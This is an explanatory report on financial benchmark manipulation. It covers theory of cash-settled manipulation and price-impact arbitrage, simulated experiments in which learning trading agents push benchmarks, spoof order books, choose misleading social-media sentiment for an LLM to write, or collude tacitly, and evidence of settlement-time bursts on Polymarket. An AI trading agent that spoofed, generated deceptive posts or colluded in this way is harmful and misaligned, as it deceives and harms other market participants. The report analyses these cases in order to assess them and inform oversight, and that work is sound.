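In 1992 Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi showed that manipulating cash-settled futures can be profitable even when everyone knows it may be happening. *Cross-product Manipulation in Electricity Markets, Microstructure Models and Asymmetric Information* (Lo Prete, Hogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out Kumar and Seppi's model and adapts it to electricity.

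The manipulator has no private information about the asset's value. It first takes a position in futures, which will settle at a later price in the spot market, where people trade the asset itself. It then trades in the spot market in the same direction. An informed trader, who does have private information about the asset's value, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons such as needing cash, also trade there. A market maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the asset's value.

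When the manipulator buys, the market maker raises the price because the orders might come from the informed trader. The futures pay out at this higher price. When the asset's true value then becomes known, the manipulator loses, on average, on what it bought. The scheme is profitable if the futures position is larger than the spot purchase. In the simple model above, the trader could buy up to twice its exposure before losing money overall because it bought gradually, whereas Kumar and Seppi's manipulator pays the final, raised price on every unit.

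The market maker also allows for the manipulation it expects, so only unexpected buying moves the price. The manipulator therefore goes long or short with equal probability and relies on the noise traders in the futures market to hide its position. Kumar and Seppi found that the profit falls to zero as the number of manipulators grows.

Lo Prete and colleagues see a serious limit in Kumar and Seppi's model, which needs the manipulator's positions to be random. If a firm keeps pushing a price the same way, other traders should learn to trade against it. Lo Prete and colleagues found no sign of random positions in Louis Dreyfus Energy Services' alleged manipulation of a US electricity market, so the model cannot explain that case. Something else would have had to stop rivals from correcting the price. The model fits a trader with a changing, private exposure better than one whose direction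 everybody can guess.

There is some evidence that exposure affects trading as these models predict. *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close* (Onur and Reiffen, 2018) examines corn futures in early 2012, when the settlement price depended only on trades on the exchange floor in the final minute. That minute accounted for about 12% of the day's floor trading but only 4.5% of its electronic trading. Active floor traders who already held larger long positions were also more likely to be buying.

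In Onur and Reiffen's model, traders have a fairly weak motive to move the settlement price. A higher settlement price reduces the collateral that a trader with a long position must post overnight, but the trader saves only the cost of funding that reduction. The match between traders' positions and their trades in the final minute doesn't prove manipulation, because a trader who was still completing a large purchase would also have bought then. Onur and Reiffen also note that when large traders hold opposite positions, their attempts to move the price may cancel out.

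### The argument that manipulation deters itself

Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that the law should leave real trades alone "regardless of the intent of the trader" (quoted in Zhang). They reasoned that a manipulator who pushes a price up by buying will push it back down by selling. To make a profit, the manipulator would need purchases to move the price more than sales do, but other traders have little reason to respond so unevenly because they cannot see why anyone is trading. The manipulator therefore ends up buying high and selling low. Fischel and Ross also expected competition between traders to discourage attempts at manipulation.

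The simple model agrees with them when E is zero. A trader who buys 10,000 units with no contract to benefit just loses 5,000.

The argument fails when the trader holds a contract that settles on the benchmark, because the trader doesn't have to sell that contract to anyone. At settlement, the whole position closes at the pushed price, and closing it doesn't push the price back. Kumar and Seppi, whom Agarwalla and colleagues quote, compared cash settlement to "an infinitely liquid market". The trader still loses on the units bought to move the price, as Fischel and Ross would predict, but gains more on the contract. Competition can reduce this gain by lowering k, though in a window of a minute or less competitors have little time to work out that a price rise doesn't reflect news.

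### Profiting from price impact alone

Manipulation is sometimes profitable even without a contract. A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings. Tsaknaki and colleagues (2026) say that dynamic arbitrage exists when a round trip has a positive expected profit purely because of how the trades move the price. Their experiment tested whether a program could learn to exploit such trades. The idea comes from Huberman and Stanzl (2004), who called it "price manipulation" in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*.

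Huberman and Stanzl proved that if price impact is permanent and the same at all times, only straight-line impact rules out these profits. For example, suppose instead that a one-unit order moves the price by 1 and a four-unit order moves it by only 2. A trader buys eight units one at a time, paying 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 above the starting price, or 36 extra in total. The trader then sells them in two orders of four. The first lowers the price from 8 to 6 above the start and the second lowers it to 4, so the sales bring in 4 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 40 extra, for a profit of 4. With straight-line impact, each sale would have lowered the price by 4, and the trader would have lost 20.

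Linear price impact does not rule out profitable manipulation if the strength of the impact changes over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a price starts at 10, each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two periods, and trades have no effect in the third. A trader who buys three units at 13 and three more at 16 can sell all six at 16 in the third period, for a profit of 9. Cash settlement works in much the same way, because the trader can push the price while trades move it and exit the position when they don't.

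A curved relation between order size and price, such as the square-root law, doesn't by itself show that a profitable round trip exists. Donier and colleagues built a model that follows the law and proved that it allows no such trades. Huberman and Stanzl's result assumes that impact is permanent and that earlier trades don't alter the effect of later ones, but neither has to be true in a real market.

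Other people's trading rules can make manipulation profitable even when price impact alone would not. Nicolai and Risteska (2025), in *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints*, studied funds that must sell when recent prices have been volatile. A trader can push the price up and back down to raise the measured volatility, then profit from the sales that the rule forces on the funds. In their calculations for a fund with one risky asset, such a profit was possible in 66.8% of simulated market conditions once the funds' holdings of that asset equaled one day's average trading volume. The trader needs only the published rule and an estimate of price impact, not a contract tied to a benchmark.

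## Do trading agents learn to move benchmarks without being told to?

In simulated markets, trading programs have learned to move a benchmark, to profit from their own price impact and to mislead other traders. The experiments differ widely in how much of this the programs learned on their own. Some experimenters included manipulative actions among the program's options, while others gave it ordinary trading orders and a reward for profit.

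According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) let an agent choose between honest orders, spoofing and "pinging", which usually means sending small orders to find out whether a large hidden one is waiting. Reinforcement learning then determined when each choice was profitable under different trading costs, penalties and market conditions. Such results could help a regulator decide how large a fine must be, but they can't show whether an agent would come up with spoofing itself, because the researchers gave it that option. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, also built spoofing into their simulated market.

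An experimenter can also build the behavior into the reward. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models retail trading habits and manipulation by rewarding agents for following price momentum and for turnover, the amount they trade. An agent rewarded for turnover will trade heavily whether or not it makes money, so its behavior is weak evidence of how an agent rewarded for profit would behave.

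### Learning to move a VWAP

Shearer and colleagues simulated a market in one security with an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Ten background traders and one manipulator each arrived at random about 50 times per session. Each time, the trader cancelled its waiting order and placed a new one to buy or sell a single unit. No trader could be more than ten units long or short. The benchmark was the VWAP of every trade in the session. The manipulator's exposure was plus or minus 40, four times the largest position it could hold in the market itself.

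The security's true value fluctuated around 100,000, and each trader had its own noisy estimate of it. A background trader worked out what a unit was worth to it, then bid up to 1,000 less or asked up to 1,000 more to leave itself a profit. The hand-written manipulator calculated its price the same way, then added a fixed amount if its exposure was positive. With an amount of 2,500, it always bid between 1,500 and 2,500 more than it thought the unit was worth. If its exposure was negative, it subtracted the amount and sold too cheaply.

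Shearer and colleagues gave the manipulator five amounts to choose from: zero, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. The background traders also had five strategies, which differed in how readily they accepted an offer already in the book. The researchers ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies, looking for equilibria, in which no trader would do better by switching. They did this for three markets with different levels of volatility and information, and in each they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose 2,500. It probably stopped short of 5,000 because a bigger push would have cost more than it added to the contract's value, as in the simple model of price impact.

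The manipulator needed a large exposure relative to trading volume. Suppose a session has N single-unit trades. Paying one point more on one of them raises the VWAP by 1/N, which earns the manipulator 40/N on its contract. If this doesn't affect anyone else's trades, overpaying is profitable only when N is below 40. In a real settlement window with thousands of trades, the exposure would have to be far larger, unless the manipulator's orders also changed other traders' prices.

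The manipulator and the background traders were both better off, but the combined gains from trading in the security fell. Trade creates value when a unit passes to someone who values it more, and the manipulator was paying more for units than it valued them. The holder of the opposite contract therefore lost more than the manipulator and the background traders gained.

A person wrote this manipulator's rule, and the search chose only the size of the push. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. Their manipulator again gave up profit in the market and gained more on the contract, with the same winners and losers as before. This experiment is the closest to the central concern about benchmarks because the payoff included the contract, as a firm's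 total profit would.

The background traders were very simple, however. They valued the security from their own information and not from its price, so they never mistook a push in the price for news. Real traders might make that mistake and move the price further. They might also recognize the push and sell heavily into it, which the cap of ten units prevented in the simulation. It's hard to say which response would matter more in a busy market.

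### Profitable round trips from limited data

Tsaknaki and colleagues removed the contract. Their agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only from dynamic arbitrage. They compared the agent with a conventional method that used the correct formula for price impact but had to estimate its parameters from data.

Each session had 21 steps. The permanent impact of an order grew with its size to the power 0.1, so an order ten times as large moved the price only 1.26 times as far. Under this rule, buying in small pieces and selling in a few large orders can be profitable. Temporary costs limit this strategy because they rise with the square of the order size.

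The learning agent saw only the time, its holdings and the price, and it trained on 500 simulated sessions. The conventional method estimated its parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders, each traded at a steady pace, and then calculated the best strategy from those estimates. The experimenters tested each result on 1,000 new sessions. Volatility here means the typical size of the random price change in one step, and the average final profits are in ten-thousandths of a unit of cash:

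| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 sessions | Conventional method, 500 orders | Conventional method, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.0020) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Intermediate (0.0030) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| High (0.0168) | 11, within the range of luck | −5,942 | −4,082 |

The conventional method did badly when random price changes distorted its estimates. At intermediate volatility, even with 5,000 orders to learn from, it estimated the exponent at 0.48 when the true value was 0.1, so it misjudged how much it could gain by trading in small pieces. At low volatility its estimate was 0.15, close enough to calculate a nearly ideal strategy and beat the agent, but it needed ten times as much data as the agent. When both had 500 examples, the agent did better at low volatility too.

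The large losses in the table probably come from occasional estimates that put the cost of trading near zero. A program that trades the maximum of 15 units in all 21 steps pays about 1.4 in temporary costs, hundreds of times the best profit available. The learning agent adjusted its orders directly according to the rewards they brought, without a formula that could be wrong, and its orders became smaller during training.

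At high volatility, the agent's average profit was only 11, with a standard deviation of 434 between sessions. If the true average were 11, it would take roughly 6,000 test sessions to distinguish it from zero. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the high-volatility setting on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, so it is the realistic one. The agent clearly succeeded only in markets about six to eight times less volatile.

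The trained agent also had more help than the word "discover" suggests. It bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last, but the experiment forced that final sale. The reward for each earlier step was price times quantity bought, minus a cost, so buying itself earned reward. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, the agent sold first instead. Either direction can make money, so the agent didn't need to learn which one did.

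The experiment had largely fixed the pattern of trades, leaving the agent to learn how much to trade. According to the formula Tsaknaki and colleagues derive for expected profit, twenty equal purchases followed by a single sale can earn at most about 0.0005. The agent earned that amount, so its order size was roughly right for the pattern. Spreading the sale over the last three steps would have earned about twice as much.

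Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps and varies the best-performing plans, to search for trading strategies in an artificial market. The market included trend followers, who buy when prices rise. The algorithm found a pump and dump on its own, buying until the trend followers joined in and then selling. The trend followers' rule created the opportunity, so no formula for curved price impact was necessary.

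### Spoofing as a sequence of orders

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) asked when a program would learn to spoof without being given a spoofing action. They answered mainly with a proof about the optimal strategy, so their result applies to any learning program able to find that strategy.

The trader in their model is a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Its reward in each period is

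change in wealth − α × (holdings)²

where α measures how much it dislikes being long or short. It can post a one-unit order to buy or sell, post a large order, trade immediately at the price others are offering, or do nothing. Orders that haven't traded expire before the next period.

Suppose the market maker holds two units and wants to sell. Its chance of finding a buyer depends on the balance of the order book at the best available prices:

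imbalance = (volume offered to buy − volume offered to sell) / (total volume offered)

Cartea and colleagues call the book buy-heavy when this number is above one third and sell-heavy when it is below minus one third. They estimated the effect for six large companies from Nasdaq data for April 2023. For four of them, the chance that a sell order at the best price traded within five seconds was:

| Share | Sell-heavy book | Balanced book | Buy-heavy book |
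|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Intel | 9.7% | 13.8% | 23.5% |
| Apple | 43.9% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| Microsoft | 55.8% | 58.4% | 62.9% |

A market maker that wants to sell can exploit this difference by first posting a large order to buy. The book becomes buy-heavy, other traders expect the price to rise, and more of them buy. In the next period, the market maker posts its sell order. In Cisco shares, its chance of selling would rise from about 10% to nearly 18%.

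Cartea and colleagues prove that two main conditions make this worthwhile for some values of α. First, sell orders must trade more often than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and less often when it is sell-heavy. Second, the chances must rise or fall steadily from one state of the book to the next, as in the table. At the five-second interval, the estimates for all six companies meet these conditions.

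Whether the program learns to spoof then depends on α. With a high α, the market maker strongly dislikes holding shares and pays to get rid of them at once. With a lower α, it posts an ordinary sell order and waits. With a still lower α, it accepts the risk that somebody will fill the large buy order, and spoofing can become the best strategy. Spoofing is also less attractive when the gap between buying and selling prices is narrow, and it does not occur in the model when the gap is zero.

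Sometimes the market maker prefers that the misleading order trades, because it then buys a unit at the lower price and is more likely to sell it quickly at the higher one. This complicates the usual definition of spoofing, which depends on an intention to cancel. In an extension with two market makers whose programs learn while trading, the programs learned to coordinate, for example by taking advantage of imbalances from each other's large orders.

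Nobody gave the program the sequence, but its list of available actions included the main component, large orders. In the model, at most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large order brings the same immediate reward as a small one and differs only in its effect on other people's behavior. A real market maker may have honest reasons to post large orders, so a real program might be slower to associate them with misleading others.

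The Nasdaq figures also come from imbalances that arose in ordinary trading. They don't show that an order placed without intent to trade would have the same effect, particularly after other traders had seen the tactic many times. Cartea and colleagues partly address this by showing that their conditions still hold when a large order only sometimes tilts the order book, provided it does so often enough to matter.

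Besides moving benchmarks that fall back on quotes, spoofing could help a trader get better prices for the trades that count towards a VWAP.

### A trading agent that writes posts

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) studies an agent that can influence prices through words as well as orders. Byrd ran the agent's orders through a simulated exchange together with recorded Nasdaq orders for nine actively traded securities. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose a quantity to buy or sell, within a holding limit of 1,000 shares, and a sentiment between −1 and 1.

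A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned the agent's chosen sentiment into a social media post. It was instructed to write as an opinionated stock analyst who had seen the latest orders and felt, for example, "extremely negative" about the share. When the agent chose a very high sentiment, the model wrote in one post that Apple was "about to experience a MAJOR MOONSHOT". A second trader read a sample of posts roughly once a minute, used another language model to judge whether they were positive or negative, and traded accordingly.

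The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it received no reward for the posts themselves. It learned to raise this reward by manipulating the posts' sentiment. It was not an especially good trader otherwise. When Byrd tested it without the sentiment trader, on a later part of the day it had trained on, it made money on average in only four of the nine securities.

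Byrd gave the agent control over the sentiment of posts and included a trader that traded on them. The agent learned to use the two together. A language model wrote the posts without any information about the agent's holdings or why it requested a positive post, so the model's instructions alone would have revealed no plan to manipulate anything.

In an experiment published in 2022, Byrd found that a sufficiently capable learning agent could also inadvertently learn to spoof when other traders watched the order book. The 2025 experiment suggests that agents can learn manipulation by the same kind of trial and error through any channel that affects prices.

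### Collusion without an agreement

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied several learning programs that each had private information about an asset's value. When a trader with good news buys heavily, the buying reveals the news and raises the price. The informed traders all earn more if they all limit their trading, but each has an incentive to trade a little more than the rest.

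The programs learned to trade less aggressively. They earned more than they would have under competition "without agreement, communication, or intent", and prices reflected their information less accurately. Dou and colleagues found two separate mechanisms. In one, a program treats an unusual price as a sign that a rival has traded too heavily and responds by trading heavily itself, so restraint is the better policy for all of them. In the other, the programs share a learning bias that leads them to give up aggressive trading after some unlucky losses and rarely try it again.

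This is the clearest case here of programs learning a behavior that nobody programmed, since their reward was trading profit and their actions were ordinary trades. It is not benchmark manipulation, because none of the programs had a contract that would gain from a false price, but it could make such manipulation easier. Informed traders normally limit how far someone can push a price by trading against the move, and programs that have learned to trade less aggressively would do less of this.

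### What was left for the program to learn

| Work | What the experimenters supplied | What the program had to find |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Spoofing and pinging as actions | When to use them |
| Shearer and Rauterberg | A contract that depends on the benchmark | Trades that lose money but move the benchmark |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | Curved price impact, a reward for buying and a forced sale | How much to buy in each step |
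| Cartea and colleagues | Large orders that tilt the book and then expire | The sequence that makes them useful |
| Byrd | A control for the tone of posts and a trader who believes them | The tone that raises profit |
| Dou and colleagues | Private information and a reward for profit | Restraint that benefits rivals as well |

An experiment on manipulation needs a market in which manipulation can be profitable, so providing that opportunity doesn't amount to building in the manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues state that learning doesn't create such opportunities where none exist. The benchmark contract in Shearer and Rauterberg's market is an opportunity that real traders have every day. A reward that favors buying, or an order whose only use is to mislead, is more artificial, and results that rely on either are weaker evidence about what a firm's agent would do.

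### Are the simulations too simple?

Byrd reports that market simulations are often criticized because the experimenter decides how participants trade, while real participants choose for themselves. Newer simulators partly address this by letting traders change their strategies after success or failure. Shearer and colleagues searched for equilibria for the same reason, but their background traders could choose only from five versions of one simple strategy, none of which involved watching for a manipulator.

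A market with many learning programs may also be harder to manipulate than a market with only one. Gufler and colleagues found that simulated AI traders performed worse when many of them interacted. Each program experimented with trades to learn, which added noise to prices and made it harder for the others to tell which of their own actions had worked. The researchers advise caution about applying results for a single AI trader to a whole market. Their finding concerns ordinary trading profits, but an agent learning to move a benchmark would also have to distinguish the effect of its own orders from this kind of noise.

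The cost of experimenting is a more practical obstacle. An agent learning in a live market must lose real money on many attempts to push the price before it can find a profitable one, and it gets only one result per settlement. Tsaknaki and colleagues used 500 sessions. Getting that many results would take about two years with a contract that settles every trading day and more than 40 years with one that settles monthly. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts would provide 500 settlements in less than two days, so live learning is much more plausible there than in natural gas futures.

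Larger exposures also make it easier for an agent to learn that moving the benchmark is profitable. In the simple model with last-price settlement, the profit from the best push grows with the square of the exposure, while the random gains and losses around it grow in proportion to the exposure. Doubling the exposure therefore doubles the ratio of profit to noise, and the agent needs about a quarter as many sessions to detect the profit. The agent that failed at realistic volatility had no contract, so its failure is weak evidence about an agent whose firm holds a very large one.

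Firms can train agents in a simulator instead of a live market, so that bad trades use computing time but lose no money. Hudson River Trading, a large trading firm, described on its technology blog in 2026 how it built a simulator from historical market data so that an agent could try different ways of using trading signals. The firm found that rewards were very noisy even in the simulator, which made learning difficult.

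An agent can learn manipulation in a simulator only if the simulated prices react to its orders. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) describes an earlier agent that was trained on recorded data, on the assumption that its orders had no effect on later prices and that nobody reacted to them. This assumption can make an agent's profits look higher than they would be in a real market, so a careful firm has a reason to add price impact.

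The agent may still learn to push the benchmark by the wrong amount. If the simulator exaggerates price impact, the agent will lose money on its pushes in the live market. The firm would eventually see the losses, but the agent would have disturbed the benchmark in the meantime. If the simulator understates impact, the agent will push too little or not at all. The same errors in estimating impact spoiled the conventional method in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, and they carry over to an agent trained on simulated prices.

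None of these experiments tested whether a language-model agent would bang the close just because its training data described the practice. The language model in Byrd's market only wrote posts, and the programs that placed orders learned entirely from their rewards.

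## What has been observed in today's automated markets?

The most detailed evidence from a live market concerns Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where Dai and colleagues found bursts of one-sided trading just before settlement. These contracts began trading on 12 February 2026, and a new one starts every five minutes, day and night. "Up" pays $1 if Bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price, and "Down" pays $1 otherwise. Until August 2026, the starting and ending prices were each a single reading from the Chainlink oracle.

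The main sample covers the first 56 days, to 8 April, and 16,073 contracts. In a typical contract, people traded about 105,000 shares, each worth $1 if it won, while about $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance. In a subset of contracts with full oracle data, Binance's price finished on the winning side about 85% of the time, and nearly always when Bitcoin had moved by more than about 0.13%.

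### Bursts before settlement

Dai and colleagues divided each five-minute period into ten-second intervals and measured net order flow on Binance, which is the difference between the amounts traders bought and sold by accepting the prices on offer. They compared the 56 days with July to October 2025, before Polymarket listed any of these short contracts. Net flow in the last ten seconds, relative to the earlier part of the period, was about 50% higher during the 56 days.

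The rise was larger in contracts where a push could still decide the result. In about 6% of contracts, Up cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The final burst in these undecided contracts, again relative to earlier trading, was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

About a tenth of the price move reversed in the ten seconds after settlement, and about a quarter in the undecided contracts. There was no such reversal in the 2025 data. News about Bitcoin should move the price for longer than ten seconds, so the reversal suggests that many of the trades were not responses to news. The traders' motive remains unclear, because a large hedge can move a price temporarily, just as manipulation can.

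When a contract was still undecided in its final seconds, the quantity dealers offered near the current price rose by about 19% on Binance and fell by about 64% on Polymarket. A dealer who sells to a manipulator on Binance risks little, since the buyer has no special knowledge about Bitcoin. But on Polymarket, selling the manipulator the side that is about to win can lose the dealer most of a dollar on every share.

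### How often the result changed

To find the contracts most likely to involve a push, Dai and colleagues divided each contract's final burst by its typical ten-second net flow earlier on. They labeled the tenth with the highest ratios, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. The final burst averaged $1.7 million in these and $68,000 in the rest. Labeled contracts were more common overnight and at weekends, when Bitcoin trading is thin.

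The researchers then checked how often the less likely side won when the burst had pushed the price its way:

| Price of the favorite ten seconds before the end | Underdog's wins after a push in its favor | Underdog's wins in unlabeled contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| 90 cents or more | 34.2% | 1.0% |

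These differences are very large, but they are little evidence of intent, because any purchase big enough to move Bitcoin's price across the strike would have the same effect, including one prompted by news. The bursts also went in both directions about equally often. When the favorite already cost 90 cents or more, 300 bursts supported it and 304 opposed it. Traders have little reason to spend money supporting a side that wins 99% of the time anyway, so the labeled group probably includes a fair number of ordinary large trades.

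The concentration in undecided contracts is better evidence. The researchers chose the labeled group using only Binance trades, yet it included a third of the undecided contracts, compared with 9.1% of the others.

### Who gained, and how much?

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so anyone can calculate the profit of each wallet, the account from which a user trades. Dai and colleagues called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 labeled contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Of 243,155 wallets, 821 met both conditions. Together, these wallets made $8.2 million on the labeled contracts and roughly broke even on the other 14,460 contracts. Dealers lost $0.6 million on the labeled contracts, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

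The $8.2 million is therefore the combined profit of wallets that the researchers selected for being profitable. It leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses on the Bitcoin trades. Some of the 821 wallets may just have been lucky. Breaking even elsewhere doesn't rule that out, because lucky wallets would also break even there. A manipulator whose pushes failed would count as an ordinary trader. The total ranges from $4.1 million to $10.0 million with looser or stricter cutoffs.

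Press reports put the transfer much lower, at about $1.28 million. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) gives that figure, drawing on Yahoo Finance's coverage, as does SMU, the Singapore university where Yu teaches. Both describe it as money that passed from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. The $8.2 million measures nearly the same thing, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The larger one is better supported because it comes from the paper's wallet-by-wallet calculation.

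As a group, the 821 wallets made about $5,100 per labeled contract, while the average burst of Bitcoin trading was $1.7 million. A single trader who collected the entire $5,100 would break even if buying and reselling the Bitcoin cost 0.3% in total. That leaves room for a profit, but less than it seems, because anyone else who held the winning side would share the gain without paying for the Bitcoin trades.

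### Could the bursts be hedging?

Dai and colleagues argue against the explanation that dealers who had sold Up shares, and so would lose if Bitcoin rose, were buying Bitcoin as protection. They point out that a nearly decided contract leaves little to hedge. They also argue that the buying came too late to match the dealers' position. In labeled contracts with an upward push, that position grew steadily to about 1,350 shares, but net buying on Binance stayed near zero until the last minute or so. Finally, the dealers could lose at most about $1,350 on those shares, which is too little to justify a $1.7 million trade.

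The argument from size is weaker than it looks for undecided contracts. When Bitcoin is at the strike price, exposure is about 0.4 × shares / s, where s is the typical price movement still to come. Between May and August 2026, s was about 0.02% for the last ten seconds. Fully hedging 1,350 shares would then require 0.4 × 1,350 / 0.0002, or $2.7 million, of Bitcoin. A program that hedged strictly by formula could therefore produce a burst of trading of the right size at the right time.

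It would be a poor program, though, because trading costs of just 0.05% on $2.7 million come to $1,350, as much as the dealers could lose by doing nothing. Hedging may explain some of the bursts in undecided contracts, but probably not most of them.

### Fifteen-minute contracts and the August rule change

Polymarket had listed a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one. The earlier contract used the same oracle and was heavily traded. To isolate its effect, Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading just before each quarter hour with trading just before the other five-minute marks, then checked how that difference had changed since the months before the launch. This controls for any general habit of trading on the quarter hour.

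The fifteen-minute contract raised net flow in the last ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and produced no detectable reversal. Bitcoin usually moves further from the strike over fifteen minutes than over five, so a small push is less likely to change the outcome. But the comparison included only 229 undecided fifteen-minute contracts, so it could easily have missed a modest reversal in them.

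In August 2026, Polymarket replaced the single readings with time-weighted averages, which count every moment in a period equally, and this allowed a second comparison. From 14 August, the five-minute contract used averages over 60 seconds. In the 79 days before the change began, the final burst was about 3.3 times as large in undecided contracts as in the others. In the 79 days from 14 August, the two groups showed no detectable difference. Before the change, underdogs priced at ten cents or less won 27.1% of the time after a push in their favor. Afterward, they won 2.5% of the time, about the same as without a push.

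The bursts in undecided contracts therefore depended on the settlement rule. This is strong evidence against news as the cause, since news about Bitcoin would not stop arriving when Polymarket changed its rules. It is weaker evidence against hedging, because five sixths of the average is already fixed ten seconds before the end, which leaves dealers less to hedge and manipulators less to gain.

The apparent winners also largely stopped profiting after the change. Between May and August, 921 wallets met the same profit test and made $7.4 million on contracts with large bursts. Of these, 323 kept trading under the new rule and made only $8,000 in total on such contracts. Wallets that had just been lucky would have stopped winning too, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether the earlier profits came from luck.

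Dai and colleagues also made a more informative comparison by applying the profit test to the 10% of later contracts with the largest one-sided flow over the whole final minute. Only 184 wallets passed, with $1.1 million in profits. Luck and ordinary skill can evidently produce profits of this kind, but probably not $7.4 million, even after allowing for people betting about a third less per contract by then.

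### Influencing the source instead of the price

Three cases from 2025 were similar to the suspected tampering with a weather sensor in Paris. They involved a vote, a map and a company's earnings call.

Polymarket settles many disputed contracts through UMA, an oracle whose token holders vote on what happened. In March 2025 they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not yet concluded one. People had traded about $7 million on the question. One large holder reportedly used several accounts to cast around a quarter of the votes, but voting for the wrong answer doesn't prove that the holder stood to gain from it. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against users' expectations but refused refunds.

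In November 2025 a Polymarket contract on the fighting in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The map briefly showed a Russian advance at about the time the contract was due to settle. The institute confirmed that someone had made an unauthorized edit, which it removed. This shows that the entry was false, but not that whoever made it was trying to win a bet.

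Coinbase's October 2025 earnings call is the clearest case of influence because it happened in public. People had bet roughly $84,000 on whether certain words would come up during the call. At the end, chief executive Brian Armstrong read out a list of them, including "staking" and "Web3". He later described this as a spontaneous joke, and there's no evidence that he had a bet of his own.

Voting with tokens would be the easiest of these methods for an autonomous trading agent, because software that already trades on a blockchain can buy tokens and vote with them much as it places an order.

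### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran automatically on a blockchain. It lent money against customers' positions, which it valued using an oracle's prices. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take opposite sides of a large futures position in MNGO, the platform's own thinly traded token. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the oracle's prices.

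The price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour. One of Eisenberg's accounts showed a large paper profit, and he borrowed about $110 million of other customers' deposits against it. When the price collapsed, he kept the borrowed money and abandoned the collateral. He later returned about $67 million under an agreement with the platform's token holders. Eisenberg didn't have to wait for a contract to settle to benefit from the false price, because the platform lent against unrealized profits.

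Eisenberg publicly defended the trades as legal. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but in May 2025 the trial judge overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because the conduct had too little connection to New York for a trial there. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to a platform that lent automatically under its own rules. The judge did not rule that pushing up the price was lawful. The CFTC and the SEC had also filed civil suits against Eisenberg in January 2023.

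### Brokers open accounts to agents

Eisenberg planned his own trades, but in 2026 several US brokers began letting customers hand such decisions to AI agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the broker Public started offering agents on 31 March, and that Robinhood opened share trading to customers' own agents on 27 May and options trading soon afterwards. Coinbase followed on 11 June with a tool for cryptocurrency. An agent that can trade both Bitcoin and a contract on its price could attempt the kind of push that Dai and colleagues describe.

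Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and says it doesn't control, supervise or audit them. On 23 June seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how it planned to oversee this kind of trading. One of their worries was that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades. One customer's account is normally too small to move the closing price of a large company's shares, but thousands of agents acting alike might move it without intending to.

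These launches show what customers can do, but not how many orders agents place. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that professional traders doubted agents would replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Those traders have jobs at stake, and their forecast is about agents that replace traders. A firm can give an agent a much narrower job, such as choosing when to send the orders that a human trader has decided on, and that may be enough for the agent to learn to push a settlement price.

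### Who or what placed the orders?

The Polymarket data don't show whether a person, a fixed program or a learning agent chose the trades. A few lines of simple code could produce the bursts by buying Bitcoin ten seconds before the contract ends if the account holds Up and the price is just below the strike. The 921 profitable wallets traded in about 20 contracts a day on average, which suggests software, though someone watching the screen for two hours a day could do it by hand.

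The data also don't link Polymarket bets to Binance trades, because wallet addresses identify accounts on Polymarket but the Binance records don't show who placed each order. Some of the 821 wallets may have belonged to people who bought Bitcoin to move the price, and others to people whose bets happened to benefit from someone else's trades. One trader can also use many wallets.

After the August rule change, an agent that was still learning might have spread its purchases over the whole final minute instead of the last ten seconds. Some trading did move earlier, but only a little, and it was not concentrated in undecided contracts. This could have happened because fixed programs were switched off, or because learning agents tried the new strategy and found that it lost money. To tell which, an investigator would need to know who owned the Binance accounts and see the code behind the orders,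 along with any agent's reward and training records.

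## What does the law require to be proved about intent?

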